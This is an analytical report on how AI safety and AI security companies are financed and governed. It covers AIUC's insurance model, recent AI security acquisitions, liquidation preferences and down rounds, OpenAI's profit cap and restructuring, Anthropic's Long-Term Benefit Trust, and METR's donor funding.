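AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. The customer chooses the auditor who gathers the other evidence, and auditors want repeat business. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that certifiers paid by the companies they certify tend to be lenient.

The podcast's host brought up the credit rating agencies, which gave high ratings to bonds that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Kvist replied that the agencies lost no money directly when their ratings were wrong, whereas AIUC would lose income from its policies.

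That's a good answer if insurance supplies much of AIUC's income. But a customer might pay $100,000 for a certificate and another $100,000 in premiums. At a 15% share, AIUC would keep $15,000 of the premiums, and only that $15,000 would depend on claims. The premium would have to reach about $670,000 for AIUC to earn as much from the insurance as from the certificate. AIUC's reputation would also suffer if certified agents kept failing, but the rating agencies faced the same risk.

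### Small losses and catastrophes

According to LawAI, which studies AI law, an insurer can make customers more careful by requiring safety standards as a condition of cover, charging safer customers lower premiums, monitoring customers, and refusing claims when a customer breaks the terms. But insured companies may also take less care because someone else will pay, a risk known as moral hazard.

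These tools work best when losses are frequent enough to measure. Suppose AIUC's partners insure 1,000 companies, each with a 5% yearly chance of a $1 million data leak. Expected claims are $50 million a year, so a safeguard that halves leaks saves the insurers $25 million a year.

Suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that one of these companies' agents causes $100 billion of damage. Preventing that is worth $100 million a year to society on average. But if the policy pays at most $50 million, the insurers' expected saving is only $50,000 a year, so they would have little reason to pay for a safeguard that is worth 2,000 times as much to society.

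The insurers would care more if one fault affected all their customers at once, which could happen because many agents run on the same few models. A thousand claims of $50 million would cost $50 billion. The insurers could demand better safeguards, or they could exclude that kind of accident from the policy, which is cheaper for them but doesn't reduce the danger.

Insurance has no effect in the most extreme case. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine points out in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* (2025) that nobody will pay for human extinction because nobody will be left to sue.

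### The founders' answer and the record of older markets

Kvist accepts that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest losses, and cites nuclear power as an example. American law requires each plant operator to buy insurance and makes the operator liable even when a supplier caused the accident. It also caps that liability, at about $15 billion by Kvist's account, and the government bears losses beyond the cap. Private insurers then have a reason to inspect plants even though they couldn't pay for the worst accident.

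AIUC hopes to approach that scale in stages. It would start by covering losses of up to tens of millions of dollars, use the data to win insurers' confidence, and eventually cover losses of tens of billions. The founders also expect to write standards for foundation models and data centers. A nuclear-style limit of $15 billion would be 300 times AIUC's launch limit of $50 million. The more ordinary losses that the founders fear could also exceed current coverage. Neely attributes to AIUC the premise that a $20 coding agent can do $200 million of damage, and a $50 million policy would pay only a quarter of that.

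The founders' other historical examples are weaker evidence about catastrophes. Fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia developed building codes, and later insurers paid for tests of electrical products and crash tests of cars. But fires and car crashes, unlike catastrophes, happen often enough for insurers to learn from their claims.

The most useful evidence comes from an AIUC employee, though the company did not fund the research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance reduces harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Trout finds that insurance has the least potential to do this for small risks and faulty products, because customers already punish companies that sell bad products. For example, a startup whose agent leaks a bank's data will lose the bank as a customer, whether or not it has insurance. Most of the risks AIUC covers today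 are of this kind. Certification may still help, since the podcast's host had seen many startups launch AI products with no protections.

Trout sees more potential for insurance against catastrophes that hurt third parties. Studies of pollution insurance fit this view. Insurance appears to have reduced harm from disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but for frequent, minor pollution it had a weak benefit at best and sometimes made companies less careful.

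But insurers rarely take on new catastrophic risks willingly. They offered no cover for nuclear plants in the early days of nuclear power, and affordable terrorism cover disappeared after the September 11 attacks. Insurers seriously modeled these risks only after governments intervened in both markets. Most cyber policies still have low limits or exclude catastrophes, even though customers want more cover. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above about $100 million, and AIUC's launch limit was half that.

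Insurers also do worse against deliberate attacks than against accidents, because criminals change their methods and may move on to another company when one improves its security. That weakens the case for relying on insurance to stop the terrorists Kvist describes.

### Where the pressure leads

AIUC's daily work tends to focus on leaks, bad advice and broken promises because those are the problems customers pay to avoid. The founders have resisted this a little. The AIUC-1 standard, for instance, covers whether a product could help someone carry out much larger cyberattacks. Kvist said this was among the most contested parts of the standard because it may not be a priority for any particular customer. The founders kept it because one disaster could set back the whole industry. That is a commercial reason to include a severe risk, but a weaker one than having to pay a claim.

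Ordinary premiums could still pay for trained auditors, incident records and insurers who know how to price AI. These would make it easier for a government to introduce compulsory catastrophe insurance later. AIUC therefore seems more likely to prepare for work on severe risks than to do much of it under present incentives. Higher policy limits, or a published, insurance-backed standard for frontier models, would be evidence that the founders' plan was working.

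Trout doesn't expect the market to provide catastrophe coverage by itself, and proposes a law requiring the few major AI developers to buy it, preferably through a single specialized mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. A venture fund couldn't own shares in the mutual, which would have only a handful of members. AIUC could sell audits and risk models to the mutual, but would still need its thousands of ordinary customers to reach a $2 billion exit.

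## Five sales of AI security companies: prices, liquidation preferences and high valuations

Most of the safety companies described so far are still independent, so estimates of their sale prices depend on an assumed revenue multiple. Actual prices are available in a related field, AI security, where five companies that test businesses' AI systems or block attacks on them have sold since 2024. Their products resemble Gray Swan's, so their prices are a reasonable guide to what a successful safety tool might sell for.

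How much founders, staff and investors each received depended on the terms of earlier funding rounds as well as the price. Those terms can leave founders and staff with a poor result even when the company sells for a good price.

### What the buyers paid

| Company and buyer | Date | Price | Capital raised | Last known valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence, Cisco | September 2024 | $400m (reported); at most $225m in Cisco's accounts | $44m | over $200m (estimate) |
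| Protect AI, Palo Alto Networks | July 2025 | $634.5m (disclosed) | $108.5m | not announced |
| CalypsoAI, F5 | September 2025 | $180m (disclosed) | $43.2m | not announced |
| Lakera, Check Point | Late 2025 | about $190m (disclosed); $300m (reported) | $30m | not announced |
| Promptfoo, OpenAI | March 2026 | not disclosed | about $23m | $86m (reported) |

The press reported much higher prices for Robust Intelligence and Lakera than the buyers' accounts support. CTech's *Robust Intelligence* puts that company's price at $400 million, but Cisco (2024) lists only two purchases that closed in the same quarter, Robust Intelligence and a smaller security company, DeepFactor, for a combined $225 million. CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* estimates Lakera's price at $300 million, but Check Point (2026) later reported paying about $190 million in cash,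 net of the cash Lakera held.

Payments to staff may explain much of the difference. When Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, it paid $607.4 million in cash and replaced the staff's old stock awards with $106.5 million of its own. It counted only $27.1 million of those awards as part of the price, because the staff had to earn the other $79.4 million by continuing to work there. The cash and all the awards add up to about $714 million, but Protect AI's investors had no claim on the staff's future pay. Cisco also agreed to pay employees of the companies it buys if they stay, and counts those payments separately. The reported $400 million for Robust Intelligence could include such payments or the value of shares Cisco already owned, or it could be wrong.

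F5 announced a price of $180 million for CalypsoAI, mostly in cash, and paid $145.2 million in cash when the deal closed two weeks later.

The next table compares the lower, recorded amounts with the exits that would return two funds. These are $2 billion for the reference fund and $500 million for a $25 million fund that holds 5% of each company, as described in Apollo's section.

| Company | Recorded price | Share of $500m | Share of $2bn | Reference fund receives | Small fund receives |
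|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | $634.5m | 127% | 32% | $79m | $32m |
| Robust Intelligence | $225m at most | 45% | 11% | $28m | $11m |
| Lakera | $190m | 38% | 10% | $24m | $10m |
| CalypsoAI | $145m | 29% | 7% | $18m | $7m |

Only Protect AI passed the $500 million threshold, and none came near $2 billion. Even at the prices reported in the press, Robust Intelligence and Lakera would fall short of $500 million. Promptfoo would have had to sell for nearly six times its last valuation to reach $500 million, and 23 times to reach $2 billion.

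If the reference fund had owned its usual stake in all four companies, it would have received about $149 million, less than 60% of its size. The small fund would have received about $60 million, more than twice its size. The reference fund might have done somewhat better, because a company that sells early has had fewer funding rounds to dilute its shareholders. But even if it had kept its full 20%, it would have needed a $1.25 billion sale for one company to return the whole fund.

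Investors did reasonably well from these sales. SiliconANGLE's *F5 boosts AI security capabilities with acquisition of CalypsoAI* (2025) said that CalypsoAI's investors had earned a strong return. The recorded prices were between three and six times the total each company had raised. Assuming investors owned 60% of each company, they made between two and four times their money on average. That is below the 5.5 times that venture firms said they require, though the earliest investors, who paid the least per share, probably did better.

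Five sales can't establish the normal price for this kind of company. They exclude companies that closed without finding a buyer, as well as any strong companies that are still independent and could sell for much more. Goodfire, for example, might have sold for much more when OpenAI considered buying it.

### How a liquidation preference divides the money

Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, while founders and staff hold ordinary shares. The liquidation preference on an investor's shares is the amount the investor collects from a sale before ordinary shareholders are paid, stated as a multiple of the money invested. An investor who put in $80 million collects the first $80 million of a sale with a one-times preference, or the first $160 million with a two-times preference.

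If the shares are non-participating, the investor must choose between the preference and a percentage of the sale. To take the percentage, the investor converts the preferred shares to ordinary ones, and will do so when the sale is large enough. If the shares are participating, the investor takes the preference and also a percentage of whatever remains. Some participating shares cap the total the investor can receive.

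The terms in the five sales are mostly private, so the next table uses a hypothetical company. Its investors put in $80 million for 20%, at a post-money valuation of $400 million, and founders and staff own the other 80%. The amounts are close to Irregular's, but the example does not describe Irregular's actual terms. Each cell shows what the investors receive, then what founders and staff receive.

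| Investors' terms | $180m sale | $300m sale | $500m sale | Investors convert above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | $36m / $144m | $60m / $240m | $100m / $400m | n/a |
| 1x, non-participating | $80m / $100m | $80m / $220m | $100m / $400m | $400m |
| 1x, participating, no cap | $100m / $80m | $124m / $176m | $164m / $336m | never |
| 2x, non-participating | $160m / $20m | $160m / $140m | $160m / $340m | $800m |

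The participating investors' $124 million, for example, is their $80 million plus 20% of the remaining $220 million. If founders own 50% of the company and staff own 30%, a $180 million sale under the 1x non-participating terms pays the founders $62.5 million and the staff $37.5 million. Under the 2x terms, the founders get $12.5 million and the staff get $7.5 million.

Most American venture rounds use a 1x non-participating liquidation preference, which costs founders nothing if the company sells for more than its last valuation. Preferred shares also usually convert automatically when a company lists on the stock market. Preferences therefore matter most when a company sells for a modest price, which is more likely if its market is small.

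When the software company Trados sold for $60 million in 2005, its preferred shareholders were owed $57.9 million. Executives received $7.8 million under a bonus plan, the preferred shareholders took the remaining $52.2 million, and ordinary shareholders got nothing. A Delaware court ruled in 2013 that the directors had not followed a fair process, but that the outcome was fair because the ordinary shares had been worthless before the sale.

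The founders in the five AI security sales probably lost much less to liquidation preferences, because their companies had raised little compared with their sale prices. CalypsoAI's investors could have claimed only $43 million under 1x preferences. Preferences came closer to mattering at Robust Intelligence. CTech put the company's valuation at its last round at over $200 million, and Cisco paid at most $225 million, so the investors in that round may have got back little more than they put in.

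The amount a company raises can therefore matter more than its valuation. If the hypothetical company had raised $20 million at a $100 million valuation, its investors would have owned the same 20%. In a $180 million sale they would have converted and taken $36 million, leaving $144 million for founders and staff instead of $100 million.

### Who wants to accept an offer

Preferred shareholders usually have a separate vote on any sale of the company, so the investors in the example could block a $180 million offer even though they own only 20%. Under 1x non-participating terms, that sale would return their $80 million after several years, with no profit. A sale at $380 million would also pay them $80 million, so they have no financial reason to help the founders bargain for a price in between.

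Suppose the company could turn down the $180 million and pursue a larger market, where it would either reach a $2 billion exit or return nothing. The table shows how likely the $2 billion exit must be for each side to gain on average, ignoring any further funding rounds.

| Investors' terms | Investors | Founders and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | 9% | 9% |
| 1x, non-participating | 20% | 6% |
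| 1x, participating | 22% | 5% |
| 2x, non-participating | 40% | 1% |

A liquidation preference makes investors more willing to accept a modest sale and founders less willing. If a company has raised a lot of money, a modest sale would mostly repay the investors, so the founder may decide to pursue a bigger market. This differs from the usual picture, in which the founder is cautious and the investor insists on a huge outcome.

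Most founders care about more than averages, but the effect is similar for a cautious founder with 10% of the company, $1 million in savings and the risk aversion assumed in the first section. This founder would need a 49% chance of the $2 billion exit to turn down the sale under the 1x non-participating terms, but only a 24% chance under the 2x terms.

The fund's partners may still prefer the gamble, because a sale that only returns the original $80 million adds nothing to the fund's profit. Investors can also block a sale as a bargaining tactic, withholding their votes until the founders or the buyer offer them more. They have a reason to do this when the buyer moves part of its payment into staff retention, since that money would otherwise have gone to the shareholders.

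Investors can also force a sale if the funding agreement includes drag-along rights, as many do. These rights require the remaining shareholders to accept a sale once specified groups, often the board and a majority of the preferred shareholders, have approved it. Founders who want to protect a safety mission should therefore check who has the power to force a sale as well as who can block it.

### When the last valuation is too high

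Suppose the hypothetical company has $8 million in yearly revenue. Its $400 million valuation is 50 times that, so its investors are paying mostly for expected growth. If the next investors will pay only ten times revenue, the company needs $40 million in revenue to match its last valuation. When a company's last valuation exceeds what its business now supports, the resulting constraint on later funding or a sale is called valuation overhang.

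Overhang is especially hard to escape in a niche market. If ten frontier developers supply the $8 million in annual revenue, each pays $800,000 and would have to pay $4 million for revenue to reach $40 million. The company could instead reach $40 million by selling to 400 ordinary businesses at $100,000 each. Founders can work this out themselves, so investors don't have to demand the change.

The company's $80 million would also last only about three years if it spent $27 million a year more than it earned. Its revenue would pass $40 million in about two years and four months if it doubled every year, but would take more than six years at 30% annual growth. In the slower case, revenue would be only about $17.6 million when the money ran out, and at ten times revenue the company would be worth $176 million, less than half its last valuation.

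None of this happens if investors keep paying 50 times revenue, as they might while enthusiasm for AI lasts. At that multiple, the slower-growing company would be worth $880 million after three years. But Alice, which has far more revenue than most testing firms, raised money at seven to ten times revenue, so founders would be unwise to count on a multiple of 50.

Zafran, an Israeli startup in ordinary computer security, is a recent example. CTech reported in July 2026 that Cisco was in talks to buy it for $150 million to $200 million, well below its last valuation, although its backers included Sequoia and Menlo. News came two days later that Cisco had invested in Zafran instead, after a founder left. The reports don't establish that the old valuation stopped the sale, but they do show that a company's price can fall even when it has well-known investors.

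### Down rounds and anti-dilution terms

A down round is a funding round in which a company sells shares at a lower price than before. According to Carta, about a fifth of venture rounds in 2023 and 2024 were down rounds, so they are a realistic possibility for founders.

Preferred shares usually carry an anti-dilution term, which gives earlier investors some protection against this. If the company later sells shares for less than they paid, they can convert each preferred share into more than one ordinary share. A full ratchet treats them as if they had paid the new, lower price. A broad-based weighted average, which is milder and much more common, adjusts their price according to how many of the cheaper shares the company sells.

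Say the hypothetical company has 100 million shares, and its investors bought 20 million of them at $4. Three years later it raises $30 million by selling 20 million new shares at $1.50. At the old price, that $30 million would have bought only 7.5 million shares. The weighted-average formula gives the earlier investors a new conversion price of

$4 × (100m + 7.5m) ÷ (100m + 20m) = $3.58

Their $80 million now converts into 22.3 million shares instead of 20 million. A full ratchet would reset their price to $1.50 and give them 53.3 million shares.

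| Protection | Founders and staff | Earlier investors | New investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Weighted average | 65.4% | 18.3% | 16.3% |
| Full ratchet | 52.2% | 34.8% | 13.0% |

The weighted average reduces the share held by founders and staff by about one percentage point, while the full ratchet reduces it by more than 14. The ratchet also dilutes the new investors, who would probably ask for a still lower price or refuse to invest until the earlier investors give it up. Earlier investors can often veto a new round, so these negotiations can drag on while the company runs short of cash.

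The new investors also get a liquidation preference. If the company then sells for $180 million and both groups of investors hold 1x non-participating shares, the investors take $110 million. Founders and staff get the remaining $70 million, or 39% of the price, although they own about two thirds of the shares.

### Worthless options

Startups pay employees partly in options, which are rights to buy ordinary shares later at a fixed price. In the United States, companies normally base that price on an outside appraisal of the ordinary shares, which are worth less than preferred shares because they have no liquidation preference. Suppose an engineer joins the hypothetical company just after investors have paid $4 a share, and she receives options on 100,000 shares at $1.20 each.

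If the company sells for $180 million before any down round, and investors hold 1x non-participating shares, ordinary shareholders divide $100 million among 80 million shares. Each share is worth $1.25, so the engineer makes $5,000 before tax. A share is worth $1 under the participating terms and 25 cents under the 2x terms, and the options are worthless in both cases. Without any preferences, the engineer would make $60,000.

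Staff can work some of this out before a sale, so overhang makes it harder to keep them. A company can lower the exercise price of its options, issue more of them, or reserve part of the proceeds of a future sale for employees, but other shareholders pay for each of these measures. For a safety company that competes with frontier developers for researchers, losing staff may be a bigger danger than the lower valuation.

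Buyers sometimes offer employees money separately from their shares. Palo Alto Networks gave Protect AI's staff $79.4 million in awards for future work, which did not depend on investors' liquidation preferences. Such awards can make a sale attractive to employees who would get little from their old shares, though they have to stay with the buyer to collect them.

### How far stated valuations exceed fair ones

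A startup's stated valuation is the price of its newest shares multiplied by its total number of shares, as if all the shares were worth the same. For the hypothetical company, that is $4 × 100 million, or $400 million. But only the investors' 20 million shares have a preference, so the other 80 million are worth less than $4 each.

Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), who also worked on the survey of venture capitalists in the first section, measured this gap in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*. They studied 135 American unicorns, private companies with stated valuations above $1 billion. They took each company's share terms from its legal filings and used an option-pricing model to estimate what each type of share would be worth across a range of possible exits. They then compared the total value of the shares with the stated valuation.

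On average, the stated valuations were 48% above the fair ones, and 14 companies had stated valuations more than double their fair ones. Ordinary shares, which employees hold, were overvalued by 56%. Almost half of the companies, 65 of the 135, had fair valuations below $1 billion.

Gornall and Strebulaev's best-known example is the payments company Square. In 2014 Square sold shares at $15.46, which implied a valuation of about $6 billion, but they estimated its fair value at about $2.2 billion. Square guaranteed the buyers that if it listed on the stock market, they would receive shares worth at least $18.56 for each one they held. It listed a year later at $9 and had to give them about $93 million of extra shares.

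A 48% gap would put the hypothetical company's fair value at about $270 million. That average may not apply to small safety companies, because the unicorns had raised many rounds and some had given investors unusually strong guarantees. The results also depend on the model's assumptions about how much a company's value fluctuates and how soon it will exit.

Investors may agree to a higher valuation in exchange for harsher terms, which matters to any founder comparing two offers. For example, one investor might offer $80 million at a $400 million valuation with a 2x non-participating preference. Another might offer the same amount at a $320 million valuation with a 1x non-participating preference, taking 25% of the company instead of 20%.

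| Sale price | Founders and staff receive: $400m valuation, 2x | Founders and staff receive: $320m valuation, 1x |
|---|---|---|
| $180m | $20m | $100m |
| $300m | $140m | $220m |
| $640m | $480m | $480m |
| $1bn | $800m | $750m |

The higher valuation is better for founders and staff only if the company sells for more than $640 million. Protect AI, which had the highest disclosed price of these companies, sold for slightly less than that.

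### When a high valuation is worth accepting

With plain 1x non-participating terms, the case for a high valuation is stronger than the warnings about overhang suggest. If the hypothetical company raised its $80 million at a $200 million valuation instead of $400 million, it would have to sell 40% of itself instead of 20%. Founders who owned 70% before the round would keep a 56% majority at the higher valuation but would fall to 42% at the lower one. Keeping that majority may matter more than the money to a company that wants to protect a safety mission.

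Alternatively, the company could sell 20% at either valuation, raising $80 million at the higher one or $40 million at the lower one. The $80 million would last twice as long. Having three years of funding instead of 18 months might let the company finish a difficult safety product before looking for more.

If the company never needs another round, founders and staff can't lose financially by raising the same $80 million at the higher valuation. In a $180 million sale, they would get $100 million at either valuation, because the investors would take their $80 million preference. In a $300 million sale, they would get $220 million after the higher valuation and $180 million after the lower one.

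Founders and staff usually come out ahead with the higher valuation, even after a down round. If the company later raises $30 million at $1.50 a share and earlier investors have weighted-average anti-dilution protection, founders and staff end up with 65% after the $400 million valuation and 49% after the $200 million one. In a large exit, where investors convert their preferred shares, the high valuation is worth more to founders and staff unless it adds about 25 percentage points to the chance that the company fails for lack of money. That chance could rise if existing investors veto the new round, new investors don't want to negotiate with them, or staff leave because their options are worthless. The risk is probably greatest for a niche company, because few new investors will believe that its market can support the old valuation.

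The high valuation therefore suits a company that can grow enough to justify it using the money it already has. At 30% yearly growth, the hypothetical company would need just over six years to reach $40 million in revenue. The $80 million would last that long if the company spent at most about $13 million a year beyond its income, roughly half the amount in the earlier example.

Investors expect more of a company with a higher valuation. Assuming the reference fund's later dilution, investors who buy in at a $400 million valuation need a $4.8 billion exit to make 7.5 times their money, compared with $2.4 billion at a $200 million valuation. Founders who hold a majority and have six years of cash can stay in a small market even if that disappoints their investors, but founders who will need more money in 18 months have to persuade someone that a $4.8 billion exit is possible.

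## Financing without a venture return target

Some funders don't need a multibillion-dollar exit, or any exit. A donor wants nothing back, a lender may accept one and a half times its money, and a customer may pay early for something it needs. A company can also sell shares to ordinary investors but limit their returns or their control. Limiting returns changes what investors want from the company, while limiting control makes it harder for them to get what they want. OpenAI began with both limits and later dropped the one on returns. Anthropic has limited only investors' control.

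### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab whose supporters pledged $1 billion. By 2019 it expected to spend billions on computing, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors and give stakes to staff. OpenAI (2019) capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment came to be worth $1.5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $500 million.

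OpenAI negotiated each later investor's cap separately and expected the caps to fall as the risk fell. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 but was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019). In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Gad Weiss cites a rumor that Microsoft's cap was 20 times its investment. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, notes that chief executive Sam Altman said the cap was in "single digits" by 2021. It also cites 2023 press reports, unconfirmed by OpenAI, that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap would double in just under four years.

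Separately, the nonprofit's board ran the subsidiary, and only a minority of directors could own stakes in it. Directors with stakes could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

OpenAI's investors had no guaranteed minimum return. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, OpenAI advised them to think of their investment as a donation. If OpenAI had stayed small, they could have lost most of their money, and the cap on their returns would never have mattered.

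A low enough cap on returns can remove an investor's reason to push for a very large exit. In the first section's example, a 5% chance of a $5 billion exit was worth an average of $31 million to the reference fund, while a likely $200 million sale was worth $20 million. If the fund had paid $16 million for its stake, a cap of ten times its investment would limit its payout to $160 million. The chance at the larger exit would then be worth an average of $8 million, so the fund would prefer the sale, as it would under any cap below 25 times. OpenAI's cap of 100 times would not have changed the fund's preference, because even the $5 billion exit would pay it only 39 times its investment.

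But a venture fund can't accept such low caps on all its companies. Under the first section's formula, lowering the highest possible return from 1,000 times the investment to 100 times cuts the average return from 2.6 times to 2.1. A cap of ten times cuts it to 1.4, which leaves the fund's own investors with little profit. A cap low enough to change investors' behavior is therefore too low for most venture funds, so the company has to find investors who will accept lower returns.

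### Why OpenAI removed the cap

Altman wrote in a letter to staff, published by OpenAI (2025), that the company needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions. He argued that the cap had made sense when one AI developer seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did with many strong competitors. Investors were also pressing OpenAI to lift the cap. Weiss cites a report that a $6.6 billion funding round in 2024 depended on OpenAI doing so within two years.

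Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* points out that the caps on investors' returns would matter only if OpenAI did extremely well, so investors who fought to remove them must have thought that possible. It also quotes the economist Luigi Zingales, who doubted that a cap of 100 times the investment made it harder to raise money. OpenAI had told California's attorney general that many potential investors had stayed away, but it blamed the nonprofit's control, not the cap.

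Former employees and outside experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan, partly because it could end the caps, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reported. The attorneys general won 20 concessions and let the plan proceed in October 2025. Everyone now holds ordinary stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

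Outsiders can't tell whether the Foundation got a fair exchange, because OpenAI has never disclosed the caps in full, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) notes. The table uses an assumed total of $1 trillion for all capped claims and leaves out the warrant and the nonprofit's earlier stake of about 2%.

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share with caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
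|---|---|---|
| $500bn | nothing | $130bn |
| $1.35tn | $350bn | $351bn |
| $3tn | $2tn | $780bn |

On these assumptions, the Foundation gave up most of the gains from an enormous success by OpenAI in exchange for a large share of the gains from a more ordinary one. Its holdings have already grown. They were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and the Foundation made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

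The Foundation kept much of its control. It appoints all the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. A special share lets the Foundation keep its power over the board even if it sells its 26% stake, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026).

But the people who use these powers are mostly the company's own directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) found that all but one member of the Foundation's board also sat on the company's, and found no sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The safety committee's chair had testified that the committee twice formally asked to delay models and met no resistance, which is some evidence that the control is real. The warrant gives the Foundation a reason not to use that control to slow the company, because the Foundation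 would earn more if the company grew quickly.

### Two arguments that limits on investors miss the problem

Weiss thinks profit caps are often ineffective, partly because some investors profit in other ways. A large technology company may invest in an AI startup to get early access to its models or to sell it computing power. Such companies took part in deals that accounted for almost 90% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate venture arms, only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic goals. A cap on Microsoft's return from OpenAI's shares did not limit what Microsoft could earn by using OpenAI's models in its own products.

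Weiss also objects that a cap can turn an investor against a safety measure that would benefit everyone. In Weiss's example, a startup is worth $100 million and two investors own half each. A new safety feature is equally likely to raise the startup's value to $120 million by preventing lawsuits or lower it to $90 million because of its cost. The table shows what one investor would receive under different caps.

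| Cap on the investor's payout | If the value falls | If the value rises | Average change from the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $45m | $60m | +$2.5m |
| $50m | $45m | $50m | −$2.5m |
| $5m | $5m | $5m | none |

An investor with a $50 million cap bears the loss if a safety feature fails but gains nothing if it works, and so has a financial reason to block it. This is a drawback when the feature would make the company more valuable. But the same caution would lead the investor to accept a modest sale rather than gamble on a larger market. For a company worried about mission drift, that may matter more than losing an occasional safety feature.

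The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic restrained the wrong people by limiting shareholders' power while giving shares to staff and suppliers. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, want profit as much as shareholders do and can do far more damage by leaving. When OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023, many staff threatened to resign and Microsoft offered them all jobs. The board reinstated Altman within days, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him left.

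Employees had a lot of money at stake, because outside investors who had been planning to buy some of their shares were pulling back. A sale three months later valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year before. Employees may also have trusted Altman, or thought the board was about to destroy the company, and by its own description the chapter's account is partly speculation. But the board had full legal control and still lost, which is strong evidence that such control isn't enough when other people can shut the company down.

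The chapter suggests linking staff shares to safety results but acknowledges that the results are hard to measure and that some harms would appear only after the shares had paid out. A company with enough money could instead pay everyone in cash.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's investors and staff can earn as much as their shares are worth, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust limits only their control. The trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. It shares the company's aim of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and choose their successors, though Anthropic chose the first five trustees.

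Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust around the time of its 2023 funding round and gave it a special class of stock with the right to elect directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust would choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The board later grew to seven seats, of which the trust fills four. Anthropic says the trust's appointees first became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined the board.

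By October 2026 the trust's appointees no longer had that majority, because one of the trust's four seats was empty and they held three of the six filled seats. loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force. The trust agreement is not public, but Weiss reports that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

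It is also unclear who would act if the trustees became too lenient. The company and some long-standing shareholders can sue them, but the *Harvard Law Review* chapter points out that shareholders are unlikely to sue trustees for allowing something profitable.

The structure Anthropic adopted for its stock-market listing also lets employees vote on a trustee-backed candidate. According to Phoenix Tech's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can object to the trust's choice for one of its four seats and put the question to employees. This guards against a foolish choice by the trustees, but it gives a say to people whose savings may depend on the share price. Some suppliers are also shareholders. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock at the listing. Broadcom, which supplies computing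 equipment and offers Anthropic financing to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion.

Investors have been willing to fund a company with this kind of trust, since Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private sale of shares alongside it. They may have accepted the trust because they respected its purpose, or because they doubted it would ever cost them much. A public case in which the trust's directors stopped something profitable would help show which reason was right. If Anthropic had stayed small, the trust would not have protected investors from losing money or made them less eager for a larger market.

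### Patagonia, a company with no owners to enrich

A trust can limit financial returns as well as control if it and a charity together own the whole company. In 2022 the family that owned Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, gave all the voting shares (2% of the total) to a purpose trust and all the nonvoting shares (98%) to a nonprofit that funds environmental work. The company expected to pay the nonprofit about $100 million a year in profits it didn't need for the business.

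Nobody can now make a personal fortune by selling Patagonia, so nobody has a financial reason to demand that it grow. If it stays the same size, the nonprofit gets similar payments each year. But the transfer of ownership raised no money. Patagonia was already profitable and could pay for its growth from sales and loans, whereas a young company with no profits would still need someone to fund it.

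Foundation-owned companies are more common in Europe than in the United States. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter reports that the limited research on them finds they do fairly well financially. They seem to do best when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners but keep some distance from the managers. According to the chapter, Anthropic's trustees, with their one-year terms, are unlikely to come to feel like owners.

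### METR and money that nobody expects back

METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents complete long tasks on their own, relies mainly on donations. In 2024 the Audacious Project, which gathers large gifts from several donors, arranged about $17 million for it. The donors get no shares and no repayment. METR's board controls it, and no investor loses money if it stays small.

METR has tested models for the largest developers without charging them, mainly to stay independent, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. A tester that depends on fees might soften a finding to keep a customer, and even if it didn't, outsiders would have to trust that it hadn't. Apollo generally asks developers to pay a market rate, which makes it less dependent on donors.

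METR refuses fees but still depends on developers for access to the models it tests. A developer that disliked METR's findings could give it less access next time, just as it could stop paying a commercial tester. Weiss calls this kind of influence informal control: a company or charity may have the right board and still depend on somebody else for money, computing or data.

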